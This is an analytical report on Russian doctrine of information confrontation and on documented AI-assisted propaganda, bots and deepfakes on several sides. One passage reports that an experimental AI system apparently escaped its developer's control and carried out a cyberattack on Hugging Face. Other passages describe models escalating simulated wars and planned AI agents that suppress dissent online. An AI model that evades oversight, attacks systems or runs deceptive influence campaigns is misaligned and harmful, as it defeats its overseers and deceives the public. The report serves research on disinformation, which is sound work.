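# Vladimir Prokhvatilov on AI in information confrontation, cognitive warfare and propaganda

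## Who is Vladimir Prokhvatilov, and what does "information confrontation" mean?

Vladimir Prokhvatilov is a Russian commentator on military technology who writes about artificial intelligence as a weapon of "information confrontation" (информационное противоборство, *informatsionnoe protivoborstvo*). Russian officials and officers use that term for rivalry between states in the information sphere, in both peacetime and war. It covers attacks on computer networks and attempts to change what soldiers, leaders and ordinary citizens believe.

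Prokhvatilov's institutional posts are unconfirmed, and his articles are commentary, not Russian policy. The government has set out its policy in its own documents, which help explain why a Russian writer on weapons might treat a chatbot or a video feed as part of the subject.

### The term and its two branches

*Protivoborstvo* means a struggle between two opponents. Translators into English usually write "confrontation" or "struggle", and sometimes "warfare", which is less precise because Russian has a separate word for war, *voina*. Russian academics use *voina* freely too. The quarterly *Информационные войны* (2015), or "Information Wars", which began publication in 2007, lists on its masthead the Russian Academy of Sciences and the Academy of Military Sciences, a learned society of mostly retired officers. Information wars are also the subject of *Особенности современных информационных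 войн в контексте глобальных социальных трансформаций* (Лю, 2026), a political science dissertation at Moscow State University.

The Defence Ministry tied the two words together in 2011, in a paper called *Conceptual Views on the Activity of the Armed Forces of the Russian Federation in the Information Space*. There the ministry defined information war as a *protivoborstvo* between two or more states in the information space, and listed its possible aims:

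- damage to information systems and to critical infrastructure;
- the undermining of a country's political, economic and social systems;
- mass psychological work on a population in order to destabilise society and the state;
- pressure on a government to take decisions that suit its opponent.

Most English speakers would call only the first item a cyberattack. The 2011 definition is almost the same as one that Russia, China and the other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security bloc, had agreed on two years earlier.

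Russian military writers divide the field in the same way, into information-technical influence, which deals with networks, data and equipment, and information-psychological influence, which deals with beliefs, morale and decisions. Two articles from the summer of 2026 give an example of each. Both appeared on the Russian-language site of the Strategic Culture Foundation (Фонд стратегической культуры), which calls itself an "analytical portal" on pages such as the author page *Юрий СТРОЕВ*. In August 2020, the US State Department reported that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service directed the foundation's online journal. Who wrote the two articles is unconfirmed, so they cannot be treated as Prokhvatilov's opinions.

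The technical example is an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *В США протестировали кибератаку стаями ИИ-моделей* (2026), OpenAI announced on July 21 that one of its experimental AI systems had escaped control and carried out the attack. This belongs to the technical branch because the target was a computer platform and the attack didn't depend on changing anyone's mind. The headline, which translates as "The US has tested a cyberattack by swarms of AI models", implies a deliberate act, although by the article's own account OpenAI described a loss of control.

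*Американский бизнес делает ставку на «промывку мозгов» с помощью ИИ* (2026) ("American business is betting on 'brainwashing' with the help of AI") is an example of the psychological branch. It opens with Deutsche Bank figures showing that the ten largest companies in the AI industry made up 45% of the market value of the S&P 500 share index in the first quarter of 2026, with Nvidia alone above 8%. Those figures measure how much investors think the companies are worth and are not evidence that anyone's beliefs have changed. But the headline shows how broad the psychological branch can be, since here it includes ordinary commercial products.

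The psychological branch includes an older and more exact idea called "reflexive control", which the Soviet mathematician and psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre began to develop in the 1960s. It involves working out how an opponent reasons, then feeding that opponent selected information, true or false, so that they freely choose the course you want. The Allies did something similar before the Normandy landings of 1944, when they created a fictitious army in south-east England and German commanders held divisions near Calais to meet it. The deception could work even if the commanders reasoned soundly, because the Allies had manipulated the information they relied on.

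Many operations use both branches. For example, an intruder might copy a politician's email (technical work) solely to publish the ten most embarrassing messages a week before an election (psychological work). This overlap is probably the best argument for the Russian habit of using one term for both.

### What the official documents contain on foreign influence

The 2011 paper is mainly about the armed forces' own conduct. In it, the ministry committed them to preventing conflicts in the information space where possible, and reserved a right of self-defence if one escalated. The paper's definition of information war includes foreign influence on Russian minds, as the "psychological" item on its list.

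The idea has a more definite place in the Military Doctrine that President Vladimir Putin approved in December 2014. The doctrine distinguishes a "military danger", which could under certain conditions lead to a military threat, from a "military threat", in which armed conflict is a real possibility. Its list of internal military dangers includes informational influence on the population, "primarily on young citizens", that aims to undermine historical, spiritual and patriotic traditions of defending the country. Under this scheme, a foreign film or website could count as a military danger even when no war is in prospect.

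Putin signed the Information Security Doctrine two years later, in December 2016, to replace one from 2000. The new doctrine was more specific about the culprits and their methods. It said that the special services of certain states were making wider use of information-psychological influence to destabilise other countries, and that religious, ethnic and human rights organisations were taking part. It also said that foreign media were publishing more material with a biased view of Russian policy. It again mentioned young people, describing them as the main target of an effort to erode "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

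Russia's current National Security Strategy, which Putin signed in July 2021, accused the United States and its allies, transnational corporations and foreign non-profit organisations of actively attacking Russian values. It warned that "information-psychological sabotage" and the westernisation of culture threatened the country's cultural sovereignty. It also alleged that large corporations were censoring users of internet platforms and pressing on them a distorted view of history and current events. This last complaint matters most for arguments about AI, because it concerns the company that decides what a user sees as much as the person who wrote the post.

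These are policy statements with no evidence attached. They show what the Russian government says it fears, but readers would need other sources to find out whether the fear is justified.

The documents also show that Russian planners intend to practise information confrontation themselves, as well as accuse others of it. The 2014 doctrine includes developing "forces and means of information confrontation" among the tasks for equipping the armed forces, and the 2021 strategy has the same aim. In February 2017 Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, told parliament that Russia had created information operations troops and that propaganda should be clever and effective.

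KHAR Center's *Russia's New Doctrine* (2026) uses the word "doctrine" for legal amendments on protecting Russian citizens who face criminal prosecution abroad. It argues that the amendments show a shift in Moscow's military and political thinking. That may be right, but the amendments change legislation and do not replace any of the documents above.

### How this differs from cybersecurity

In Western usage, cybersecurity normally refers to protecting computers, networks and data, regardless of what the data means. Specialists often reduce it to three properties: confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (nobody has altered it without permission) and availability (the system works when its users need it).

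Suppose a foreign newspaper publishes an accurate report on Russian military casualties, and people in Russia read it on a normally working website. Nobody has stolen, altered or blocked anything, so there is no cybersecurity incident. But the report could count as a threat to information security under the 2016 doctrine, because its drafters objected to bias and harm to values, and a true report can be unwelcome on both grounds. Russia has acted in line with this view. In March 2022, days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the authorities blocked Facebook and parliament made spreading "false information" about the armed forces a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors have used that law against people who repeated well-documented reports of civilian deaths.

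The contrast is only partial, since Western armies have long had units for psychological operations, and the European Union acted against content when it suspended the broadcasts of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in March 2022. Western analysts also drop the narrow vocabulary when they write about Russia. *Can AI help Russia Decisively Improve its Information War Against the West?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, is about influence and quotes a claim in a US military journal that countries skilled in AI "could gain significant leverage in international relations through influence operations". Western governments do treat some content as a danger, but they mostly handle it under separate laws and institutions from network defence, whereas Russian doctrine has a single concept for both.

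The other difference is that the Russian concept assumes the contest over people's minds is already going on and has no obvious end. Western military lawyers put great weight on whether an act amounts to an armed attack, and most hostile publicity falls far below that threshold. The Russian idea of a "military danger" has no such threshold. Here too the practical gap is smaller than the conceptual one, because American and British agencies also operate in foreign networks in peacetime. Bazavluk and Kovalev (2025), in *Information Warfare in a Multipolar World*, likewise place the subject within the formation of a new world order that is still in its infancy.

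### The vocabulary of AI and influence

An **influence operation** is an organised effort, often covert, to shift the opinions or behaviour of a chosen audience. **Cognitive warfare**, a broader and vaguer term that became common in writing for NATO around 2020, is action intended to change how people think and decide, not only what they are told. For example, a campaign that persuades voters of one false story is an influence operation, while one that leaves them unwilling to trust any source would be closer to cognitive warfare. In practice, writers often use the terms interchangeably.

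A **bot** is a social media account run wholly or partly by software. Early bots mostly repeated fixed messages, which made them fairly easy to spot. A language model can give each account its own wording and let it reply to strangers, so searching for identical posts no longer finds many bots.

A **deepfake** is a video, sound recording or image made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. To imitate a voice, for example, a system extracts its characteristic sound from real recordings and then generates new sentences in that voice. The Russian literature covers deepfakes mainly under the psychological branch of information confrontation. *Iskusstvennyj intellekt i geopolitika* ("Artificial intelligence and geopolitics"), a report from the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, has one chapter on AI and military power, and separate chapters on information-psychological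 security and the malicious use of deepfakes.

A **recommendation algorithm** is the software by which a platform chooses what each user sees. A common design predicts how likely the user is to take various actions on each post, multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a click × chance of a click) + (weight of a share × chance of a share) + …

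Say a click has weight 1 and a share has weight 10. A post with a 30% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a share scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A post with a 10% chance of a click and a 5% chance of a share scores 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, and goes higher in the feed, although fewer people are likely to open it. If the company cuts the weight of a share to 2, the scores become 0.32 and 0.2 and the order reverses. (The numbers are invented, but the effect is general.)

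Ranking fits easily into the Russian concept because a company can change what millions of people read without writing a word or publishing anything false. The accusation is hard to settle from outside because changing the weights to sell more advertising can look much the same to users as changing them to favour a political message. Only the company's internal records would show which it had done.

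**Sovereign AI** means AI models built and controlled within one country. As a Russian policy aim, it follows from the complaint in the 2021 strategy that foreign companies shape what Russians see and read. A government that regards this as a security threat will want systems it can control. Domestic control would shift power over rankings and chatbot answers, and so over what users see, from foreign companies to the Russian government.

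## What does Prokhvatilov say about Western AI, and do other Russian analysts agree?

Searches turned up no article by Prokhvatilov or interview with him about Western AI, so his views on it are unconfirmed, and it is unclear whether he agrees with other Russian analysts.

Those analysts agree that AI gives its owners power over what people believe, but they disagree about who is using that power against Russia. Some blame American intelligence agencies, some blame technology companies, and others describe a bias in chatbots that could have arisen without anyone planning it. By late 2026, Russian officials and commentators were also accusing Ukraine.

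### Algorithms and "digital hegemony"

Sorokin (2025) makes the broadest accusation. In *Architecture of US Digital Hegemony*, Sorokin, who teaches politics at the Russian government's Financial University in Moscow, describes a system in which American agencies, companies, think tanks, universities, hackers and online influencers take part in information war against Russia. He defines digital hegemony as dominance of the information space through control of data, media platforms and algorithms, which lets the dominant party influence the values and behaviour of its chosen audiences. The idea adapts "cultural hegemony", the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's term for a ruling class's ability to make its outlook seem like common sense.

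According to Sorokin, algorithms contribute by targeting content at particular groups, automating disinformation campaigns, and creating "filter bubbles", in which users mostly see material that fits what they already think.

The 2021 National Security Strategy had already accused large corporations of pressing a distorted view of events on their users. Sorokin goes further by putting US military and intelligence bodies in charge of the whole system, with the companies among the institutions they oversee. His argument therefore depends on evidence of coordination, and his evidence is uneven. He cites a 2024 report for the US Air Force by the American research organisation RAND, which names agencies involved in information warfare, including the National Security Agency and Cyber Command. The report is good evidence that such bodies exist, which the United States does not hide. But his figures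 for the size of the system in 1989, about 5,000 small institutions and more than 60,000 specialists in behaviour and "mind control", come from an online video about a conspiracy of psychiatrists funded by the Rockefellers. He then says that the scale has only grown since.

Sorokin also cites statistics on computer crime and cyberattacks, but they don't show who directed the attacks or measure persuasion or the use of AI. Russian police recorded 765,400 offences involving computers or telecommunications in 2024, up from a little over half a million in 2022, and the security company Rostelecom-Solar reported a 700% rise in cyberattacks on Russian organisations in 2022. Sorokin concedes that foreigners did not organise all of the recorded crimes. He can treat the figures as evidence about information war only because the Russian concept covers both network attacks and propaganda.

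Sorokin's list of American institutions was also partly out of date. It includes the US Agency for International Development, which Washington was dismantling when the article came out in June 2025. He uses the campaigns of the State Department's Global Engagement Center as a case study, although the center had closed six months earlier.

Alexander Yakovenko sees the balance of power between governments and technology companies differently. Yakovenko, a former ambassador to London, heads a committee of the expert council that advises Russia's Security Council. In early 2025 he wrote in Форпост Северо-Запад's *The Future World and Artificial Intelligence Technologies* that transnational IT companies were gaining the power to make decisions once made by states, such as who may use mobile internet or cloud services. He says governments often give up control of technology or delegate it to corporations,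 and he expected little change under Donald Trump. If he is right, Sorokin is wrong to place the companies below governments.

Yakovenko calls the result "cyber-colonization", in which a few states own the new tools and everyone else consumes them. He says the consumers must make policy with older AI systems that analyse information more slowly. He adds that political leaders will find this "digital imperialism" hard to recognise because it is latent. This makes the claim difficult to test, since a lack of visible imperialism would count as evidence for it.

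Fedorchenko (2025), a political scientist at Moscow State University, takes a third view of the companies in *Smart Polemos*. He expects technology corporations to try out methods of manipulation first, and states, parties, hackers and terrorists to adopt them afterwards. One of his examples is a survey of 11,000 shopping websites that found 1,818 "dark patterns", design tricks that push people into choices against their interest. The usual aim there was to sell something. His other example is YouTube, whose algorithms he says are meant to lengthen viewing time and adjust users' political views. His evidence for the political aim is an observation from 2016 that people who watched videos of Trump were then offered material on Holocaust denial and white supremacy. An algorithm designed only to lengthen viewing time could have produced the same recommendations.

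### Chatbots, bots and generated text

Fedorchenko's best evidence on chatbots comes from an American company. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic put questions from two international opinion surveys to a language model, and compared the probabilities it gave to each answer with the share of people in each country who had chosen that answer. (To take invented numbers, if 70% of Russians pick the first option and the model gives it a probability of 20%, the match with Russia is poor.) They did this in three ways:

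- With no country mentioned, the model's answers were closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and Latin American countries. They were less like opinion in Russia or China.
- When the researchers asked how someone from a particular country would answer, the answers moved, but Fedorchenko reports that they reflected stereotypes more than real knowledge of Russian or Chinese values.
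- When the researchers put the questions in Russian, the answers still resembled American, Canadian and European opinion more than Russian opinion.

The last result matters most for the Russian debate, because a Russian speaker could use a foreign chatbot entirely in Russian and still get answers with a Western slant. However, the result covers only one model from 2023 and does not show whether the slant was intended. Baysha and Trofimov (2026) give a simpler explanation in *On the Ideological Biases of Generative AI*, a study of how ChatGPT presents the war in Ukraine. A model trained on Western media can reproduce the Western-centred view of world events that it learned from those texts.

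This departs from the 2016 Information Security Doctrine, which complained about biased foreign media. A chatbot's slant fits that complaint, but a newspaper has an editor who can be accused of choosing the slant, and in the case Baysha and Trofimov describe there may be no such person. If so, any harm to Russia would occur without anyone running an operation against it.

Fedorchenko is also worried about fake people. He cites an experiment at Brigham Young University in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, imitated the answers of American Democrats and Republicans well. In another study, an AI system interviewed 1,052 people, and researchers used the transcripts to build a simulation of each person. Fedorchenko says the simulations reproduced people's answers with 85% accuracy. More precisely, they matched people's survey answers 85% as well as those people matched their own answers when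 asked again two weeks later. Fedorchenko concludes that synthetic users could be used to provoke information conflicts.

But both groups of researchers were imitating Americans. If models fall back on stereotypes when asked to answer as Russians, as the Anthropic experiment suggested, they should imitate Russians rather clumsily. Fedorchenko doesn't discuss this tension between his two pieces of evidence. The tension may also have faded as models improved.

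Fedorchenko's example of actual bots is a network that American researchers found on X in 2023. Its accounts used pictures of people and replied to one another to give the impression of conversation, and they mainly promoted cryptocurrency and dubious websites. On state use, he cites a 2024 report by The Intercept, an American news site, that US special operations forces wanted technology to generate convincing online profiles of people who do not exist. He supposes that American specialists would use AI to discredit the policies of US adversaries and to justify sanctions or attacks, but allows that the reporter's fears may be greatly exaggerated.

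Fedorchenko cites mixed evidence on whether tailoring such messages to the reader makes them more persuasive. In two studies, text that a model had tailored to the reader's personality worked better than untailored text. In an Oxford experiment with GPT-4, tailoring made no clear difference, and the general messages were persuasive anyway. If the Oxford result holds, a propagandist doesn't need personal data about each target, which makes the work cheaper and removes one advantage of owning a large platform. That would weaken the part of Sorokin's argument that rests on control of data.

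In late 2026 the Russian press carried more immediate accusations against Ukraine. Nakanune.ru (2026) reported in November that Deputy Defence Minister Dmitry Shcherbinin had told *Kommersant* that Ukrainian forces were using neural networks to act on the information resources of Russian units. On December 5 Roman Romachev, who runs the private intelligence firm R-Techno, told the state news outlet Vesti (2026) that Ukraine's military centre for psychological operations was using emotional AI-generated clips to capture the news agenda. He said that one neural network writes a text and a second turns it into a video. The method is feasible, but Romachev gave no example of a clip that the centre had made.

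### Deepfakes

Fedorchenko analyses deepfakes using a model of "political intrigue" by another Russian political scientist, V. V. Razuvaev. An intrigue has a client, a hidden aim, a target and at least two moves. The client first orders a deepfake and spreads it, then exploits the scandal.

The model fits a Belgian case from May 2018 well. In a video, Donald Trump seemed to mock Belgium over the Paris climate agreement, and some Belgians were angry at the interference. A Belgian party, sp.a, had paid a studio to make the video. The second move was to direct the attention to a petition for action on climate change.

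It also fits the calls that voters in New Hampshire received in January 2024, in which an artificial copy of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted ordering the calls. He had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals for the nomination, and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Phillips condemned the calls, and US regulators fined Kramer $6 million.

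Fedorchenko's evidence is weaker for India and Bangladesh. In 2024 fake clips showed two Bollywood actors, Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh, criticising India's ruling party or its leader and endorsing the opposition Congress party. In Bangladesh a fake photograph from 2023 showed an opposition politician in a bikini. Fedorchenko infers from the context that the target's political opponents ordered the fakes. That is plausible, but a supporter acting alone, or someone who wanted the opposition blamed, could have produced the same clip. He says he found a client and a multi-move plan in every case, but that finding is less convincing because the model leads him to look for both.

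In all of these examples, the person or party Fedorchenko identifies or suspects was fighting a domestic opponent, so the examples give little support to the charge that the West uses deepfakes against Russia. The Defence Ministry's 2011 definition of information war was about states, and his examples widen the subject to party politics.

Russian internet users do make that charge. RUSI's *Russia, AI and the Future of Disinformation Warfare*, a study of online conversations among people in or close to Russian influence networks, found them discussing AI in practical terms, criticising existing disinformation methods and recruiting people with technical skills. According to RUSI, Russian AI enthusiasts fear that the West is better at this than Russia, and they allege that Ukrainian and Western agencies have used AI to fake videos of Russian officials and intercepted calls between Russian soldiers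 and their relatives. Their fear is relevant because some of them have a professional interest in the subject. But it doesn't prove that a given recording is fake, and Russian commentators would have reason to dismiss a soldier's embarrassing call home as fake. The study did not assess planning by senior Russian intelligence officials, who may see things differently.

Fedorchenko himself cites evidence that deepfakes may not matter much. In a Dutch experiment, participants found a deepfake no more convincing than the same message in text. The researchers concluded that deepfakes alone did not increase political polarisation, though they did find an indirect effect, a fall in trust in the news. He contrasts this with a figure from Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks, which reported that the use of deepfakes rose by more than 245% in 2024. Both findings can be true, since people can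 make many more deepfakes even if they don't work very well. If the main effect is lower trust in the news, the number of deepfakes may matter more than the quality of any single one.

### Is this a new kind of war?

Fedorchenko uses "smart polemos" (from the Greek for war) to mean the use of AI in armed conflicts, including information wars. He divides its tools into digital manipulation and cyberweapons, which is close to the doctrine's split between psychological and technical influence. He draws on an older theory by Sergei Rastorguev, a founder of the Russian study of information war, who held that the aim of such war is to make a system act in someone else's interests instead of its own. Rastorguev applied this to values as well as decisions, so his theory is broader than reflexive control.

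Other academics are less sure that AI has created anything new. Medushevsky (2023), in *Cognitive War*, asks whether cognitive war is a fundamentally new type of war or only a variety of hybrid war, which combines military force with economic, political and informational pressure. Gavrov and Eremkin (2025), writing on AI in the journal *Voprosy politologii*, tie information war closely to combat. Their view is narrower than the official position, which includes peacetime, and would leave out most of what Sorokin describes.

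Fedorchenko is not quite consistent about whether AI is used in combat. In his abstract he says that it is used for psychological manipulation more often than for combat, but near the end of the article he says that it is used only for manipulation so far. Yet just before this he describes Lavender and The Gospel, two Israeli systems that process intelligence for military operations in Gaza. Lavender marks and ranks people as suspected militants.

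He also cites an experiment in which five language models from 2023 or earlier made decisions for imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts, in some cases as far as nuclear weapons. The result is a reason to keep such models away from military command, but it has little to do with changing people's beliefs.

A Strategic Culture Foundation article from August 2026, whose authorship is unconfirmed, applies the argument to institutions. It says the West has spent fifteen years building an infrastructure of information confrontation, and its examples include the EU's East StratCom Task Force, the French agency VIGINUM and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. European governments describe the first two as defences against foreign disinformation, and the British centre mostly protects networks. Whether one sees a unit that publicly rebuts Russian claims as defending or attacking depends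 largely on whether one thinks the claims are true. Fedorchenko similarly presents Moscow's information operations troops as a defensive response to Western threats.

Evgeny Pashentsev, who coordinates an international research group on the subject, starts from "malicious use" of AI rather than a list of hostile states. The group's June 2024 report covers threats to psychological security in the BRICS countries, the bloc that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Pashentsev sorts these threats into three levels. At the first, panic or hype distorts the public image of AI itself. At the second, someone uses AI to do another kind of harm, such as an attack on infrastructure, and fear follows as a side effect. At the third, psychological damage is the main purpose, as with a deepfake meant to cause panic. Criminals, companies and governments can all do these things. This scheme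 is more useful than Sorokin's for sorting incidents, because an analyst can apply it before knowing who was responsible.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether the threat is real. In a paper for a military research centre at MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university, Nemchenko (2023) called AI the media equivalent of "Star Wars", President Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield, which Nemchenko regards as a geopolitical bluff. If the comparison were sound, Russia's main risk would be wasting money in response. But it has aged badly, because Reagan's shield never worked, whereas anyone can now have a chatbot write propaganda. Still, Nemchenko's suspicion of hype would be a useful check on claims like Sorokin's, and it overlaps with the first of Pashentsev's levels.

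Such dissent has limits in Russia. Sorokin's article carries the official labels for Meta ("extremist organisation") and RAND ("undesirable"). Authors who work under such rules, often at state universities, have good reasons not to write that the Western threat is small, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be elsewhere.

### Sovereign AI as the proposed answer

Putin called for sovereign AI in October 2025. At an AI conference the following month, he said that Russia could not accept critical dependence on foreign systems, because language models can influence people's values and view of the world. The 2021 strategy made the same complaint about internet platforms. Inforos (2026) reported that in November 2026 Putin also described AI as a powerful tool for inflicting military damage.

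Yakovenko supports Russian-made systems and wants Russia to export digital sovereignty as well as protect it. He sees DeepSeek, the Chinese model that he thinks outperformed OpenAI's at lower cost, as encouraging proof that breakthroughs can happen outside the United States. DeepSeek's developers released the model for others to run on their own machines, so Russians can use it without depending on American companies. But it is an awkward example for a Russian sovereigntist because it was trained in China and its answers on political subjects reflect Chinese rules.

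Fedorchenko proposes a "digital ecumene" (from the Greek for the inhabited world), a common digital space for a state and its allies. This is less strict than sovereign AI in the usual sense, since the allies would share it. He also wants a person, company or state to be responsible for what an AI system does, which would apply equally to Russian and American systems.

The strongest argument for a Russian model is that it could correct the slant that the Anthropic researchers measured. Developers could train it on more Russian text and check its answers against Russian surveys. But the government could then influence those answers, and a model that follows official policy could be as far from what Russians think as an American one is. A Russian chatbot would also not stop foreign deepfakes from reaching Russian phones, which would take separate projects for detection or blocking.

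It is also unclear whether Russia can build a sovereign AI that people want to use. T-invariant's *"Sovereign" Means Military* (2025), a critical account from a Russian-language science outlet, describes Russia as behind in large language models and in the most powerful supercomputers. It argues that Russia's sovereign AI gives priority to military uses, where huge computing power matters less. If so, the money is going mainly to drones and other weapons, although the public argument for sovereignty is largely about values and information. The enthusiasts in the RUSI study were keen to use AI in information warfare but frustrated by the limits of the Russian platforms available for it.

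## What is documented about AI in Western and Russian influence operations?

The US military has used covert accounts and AI-generated material to influence foreigners, including Russian speakers, which supports part of the Russian charge. However, the publicly documented operations targeted people outside Russia, and most of the AI in them was crude.

### American accounts and websites

The best evidence comes from *Unheard Voice* (2022), a study by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory of two overlapping sets of accounts that Twitter and Meta removed for deceptive behaviour in the summer of 2022. Using data the companies provided, the study covers almost 300,000 tweets from 146 Twitter accounts, plus 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. Some of the Twitter accounts belonged to a programme of foreign-language news sites that the US military openly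 sponsored. The rest posed as private individuals or independent media. The researchers used the accounts' followers, language and hashtags to identify four audiences: Iran, Afghanistan, the Arabic-speaking Middle East and Central Asia.

The Central Asian campaign comes closest to what Russian analysts describe. Its operators wrote almost entirely in Russian, praised American aid and attacked Russian foreign policy. They were busiest around the invasion of Ukraine, with up to 200 posts a day. They also used two Russian social networks, VKontakte and Odnoklassniki, where people in Russia could have read their posts, but their intended readers were Russian speakers in Central Asia.

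These campaigns used AI mainly for profile pictures, with faces made by an early kind of image generator. Scheduling software probably did some of the posting, since accounts in three of the groups nearly always posted in the first second of a minute. The tweets got little response, averaging 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets each, and only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. Two Central Asian videos, one of them about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert, did get hundreds of thousands of views on Facebook.

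The researchers did not name an organisation behind the covert accounts, but in November 2022 Meta linked the part of the network on its platforms to people associated with the US military.

Renée DiResta, who co-wrote *Unheard Voice*, later found that the method had changed. Her *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (2026) describes seven newer news sites that share code and a vaguely worded notice of US government funding. General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor that ran the military's original sites from 2008, was buying Google advertisements for all seven. Posts from the sites' main accounts on X had more than 67 million views. One Spanish-language outlet, *Entorno Diario*, accounted for 56 million with 227 posts, while its English version got 2,426 views from 135 posts. Views on the small accounts jumped into the hundreds of thousands and then fell back to almost nothing. DiResta concludes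 that someone had paid to promote particular posts, though X has no full public record of advertising to confirm this.

*Kontur Novosti*, one of the seven sites in this American operation, publishes anti-Kremlin news about Russia in Russian. Russia has blocked Facebook, and the site's advertisements on Meta's platforms targeted Ukrainian regions, including Kharkiv and Odesa.

DiResta checked 42 *Entorno Diario* articles, with help from two language models, and found only one major factual error. The bias was in the choice of stories. About 70% of the 553 articles DiResta recovered mentioned China, and none seemed to present its role in Latin America favourably. Some suspicious readers asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, whether particular posts were true. In the replies DiResta read, Grok assessed the facts but never identified the US government as the funder. A chatbot that checks one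 claim at a time will easily miss propaganda built from selected true stories.

### What the Pentagon wants from AI, and what it has used

A much more ambitious use of AI appears in a document from US Special Operations Command. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) describes it as a wish list of technology that the command hoped to buy within five to seven years. On influence operations, the command wanted:

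- AI agents that would read online discussion, reply to posts and "suppress dissenting arguments";
- automatically written source material for friendly posts to cite;
- access to the profiles of people who tried to discredit its messages, so that the software could tailor messages to them;
- simulations of whole societies, on which planners could test a campaign first.

The command also still wanted deepfake technology, which it had requested by 2023. A spokesman confirmed the command was pursuing AI tools and said humans would oversee them. This is good evidence of what the command intended, but it doesn't show that anyone had built or bought the system. The passages The Intercept quoted do not name Russia as a target.

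The clearest case of actual use is in Latin America. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America* (2026) examines La Tilde, a site that mixes personal finance tips with praise for US military operations. A defence official told the reporters that the special operations command for the region ran the site. A text-detection service classed several articles as partly or wholly machine-written, but such services make mistakes. The site's pictures are better evidence because many of their file names contained part of the prompt used to generate them. They included a White House with missing columns and a diploma with garbled lettering.

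That falls far short of autonomous agents that argue with critics. But successful covert operations are less likely to be reported, so the public record may understate American capabilities. The US military has also shown that it is willing to deceive civilians. A 2024 Reuters investigation, cited by The Intercept, found that the Pentagon had secretly run accounts calling a Chinese Covid vaccine fake.

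*Artificial Intelligence and Military Information Support Operations in Strategic Competition* (2025), from the US Joint Special Operations University, argues that special forces need AI in their doctrine to achieve "cognitive superiority" over Russia and China. Its proposals include real-time analysis of public mood and "deepfake counter-messaging", which could equally mean answering an enemy's deepfakes or making one's own.

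NATO's publications on cognitive warfare are more ambiguous. François du Cluzel's 2020 study for the Innovation Hub, which NATO's Allied Command Transformation sponsors, treats the human mind as a new battlefield. It mostly presents NATO countries as targets, with Russia and China among the attackers. In 2021 NATO held a competition for tools to counter cognitive warfare. But Allied Command Transformation's definition of cognitive warfare includes influencing and disrupting people's thinking, as well as protecting it, to gain an advantage over an adversary. Russian critics can fairly say that this definition leaves room for attack, but they would need other evidence to show that NATO has carried one out.

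### Bots in the Twitter debate about Ukraine

Researchers have found many likely bots on both sides of the online argument about the war in Ukraine. For *#IStandWithPutin versus #IStandWithUkraine* (2022), Smart, Watt and colleagues at the University of Adelaide collected 5.2 million tweets with hashtags supporting either side, posted from the day before the invasion to March 8, 2022. They assigned each account to the side whose hashtags it used more often, which made 90.16% of accounts pro-Ukrainian, 6.80% pro-Russian and the rest balanced. These percentages include human users, so they don't show what share of the bots supported each side.

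To look for bots, the researchers took a random sample of about a quarter of the accounts that had tweeted in English. They ran the sample through Botometer, a program that estimates how automated an account is from features such as its age and profile picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, pro-Ukrainian accounts averaged 0.43 and pro-Russian accounts 0.42. There were about 13 times as many pro-Ukrainian accounts, so if bots were equally common on both sides, there would have been far more pro-Ukrainian bots.

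But Botometer is a poor tool for counting bots. For part of their analysis, Smart and colleagues needed a cut-off, so they put an account in a bot category if any of its scores exceeded 0.43. That put about 256,000 of the 475,000 classified accounts, or 54%, in bot categories, which is probably far too many. They say the score is better for measuring how bot-like an account is than for classifying it. Botometer also can't show who runs an account. The pro-Russian figures may be too low, since Twitter removed more than 100 accounts in early March for manipulating the pro-Putin hashtag.

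Other studies had different results. *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine* (2022) also used Botometer, and reports that 20.28% of accounts spreading pro-Russian messages were bots, compared with 14.25% of those spreading pro-Ukrainian messages. *An Analysis of Twitter Discourse on the War Between Russia and Ukraine* (2023) looked at newly created accounts and found that the side with more bot activity depended on the measure. Its authors suspected that the pro-Russian bots were better disguised.

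It is harder to establish whether the bots changed anyone's mind. The Adelaide team found that words of fear and worry became more common several hours after a rise in some kinds of bot activity. The test measured only whether bot activity helped to forecast those words, and news from the front could have caused both the activity and the words. The team also estimated which groups' wording other groups later picked up. By that measure, pro-Russian accounts that did not look like bots were the most influential. These findings are limited evidence about Russian opinion, since the bot scores came from accounts tweeting in English and Russia blocked Twitter in early March 2022.

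### Deepfakes shown to Russians

On June 5, 2023, television and radio stations near the Ukrainian border broadcast a fake address in which Putin appeared to say that Ukrainian troops had invaded three Russian regions, declare martial law and announce an evacuation. DW's *Russian TV and radio stations hacked with fake Putin message* (2023) reports that the Kremlin confirmed the hack and that one station, Radio Mir, said it lasted around 40 minutes. Semafor (2023) reported that viewers in some border cities saw a video version.

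This is the best-documented case of a deepfake aimed at the Russian public, but nobody has established who made it. *Air War*, an article by the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, describes similar intrusions in the same month. In one, hackers broadcast air-raid sirens on Russian radio. In another, the Free Russia Legion, a group of Russians fighting on Ukraine's side, asked people in Crimea to report Russian troop movements. Pro-Ukrainian hackers are therefore plausible suspects for the Putin address, but there is no public evidence that a Western government was involved.

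The effect is also unclear. Bogdan Litvin, of the Russian anti-war movement Vesna, told RFE/RL that frightening people with sirens and rocket warnings would not turn them against the war and might rally them behind the authorities.

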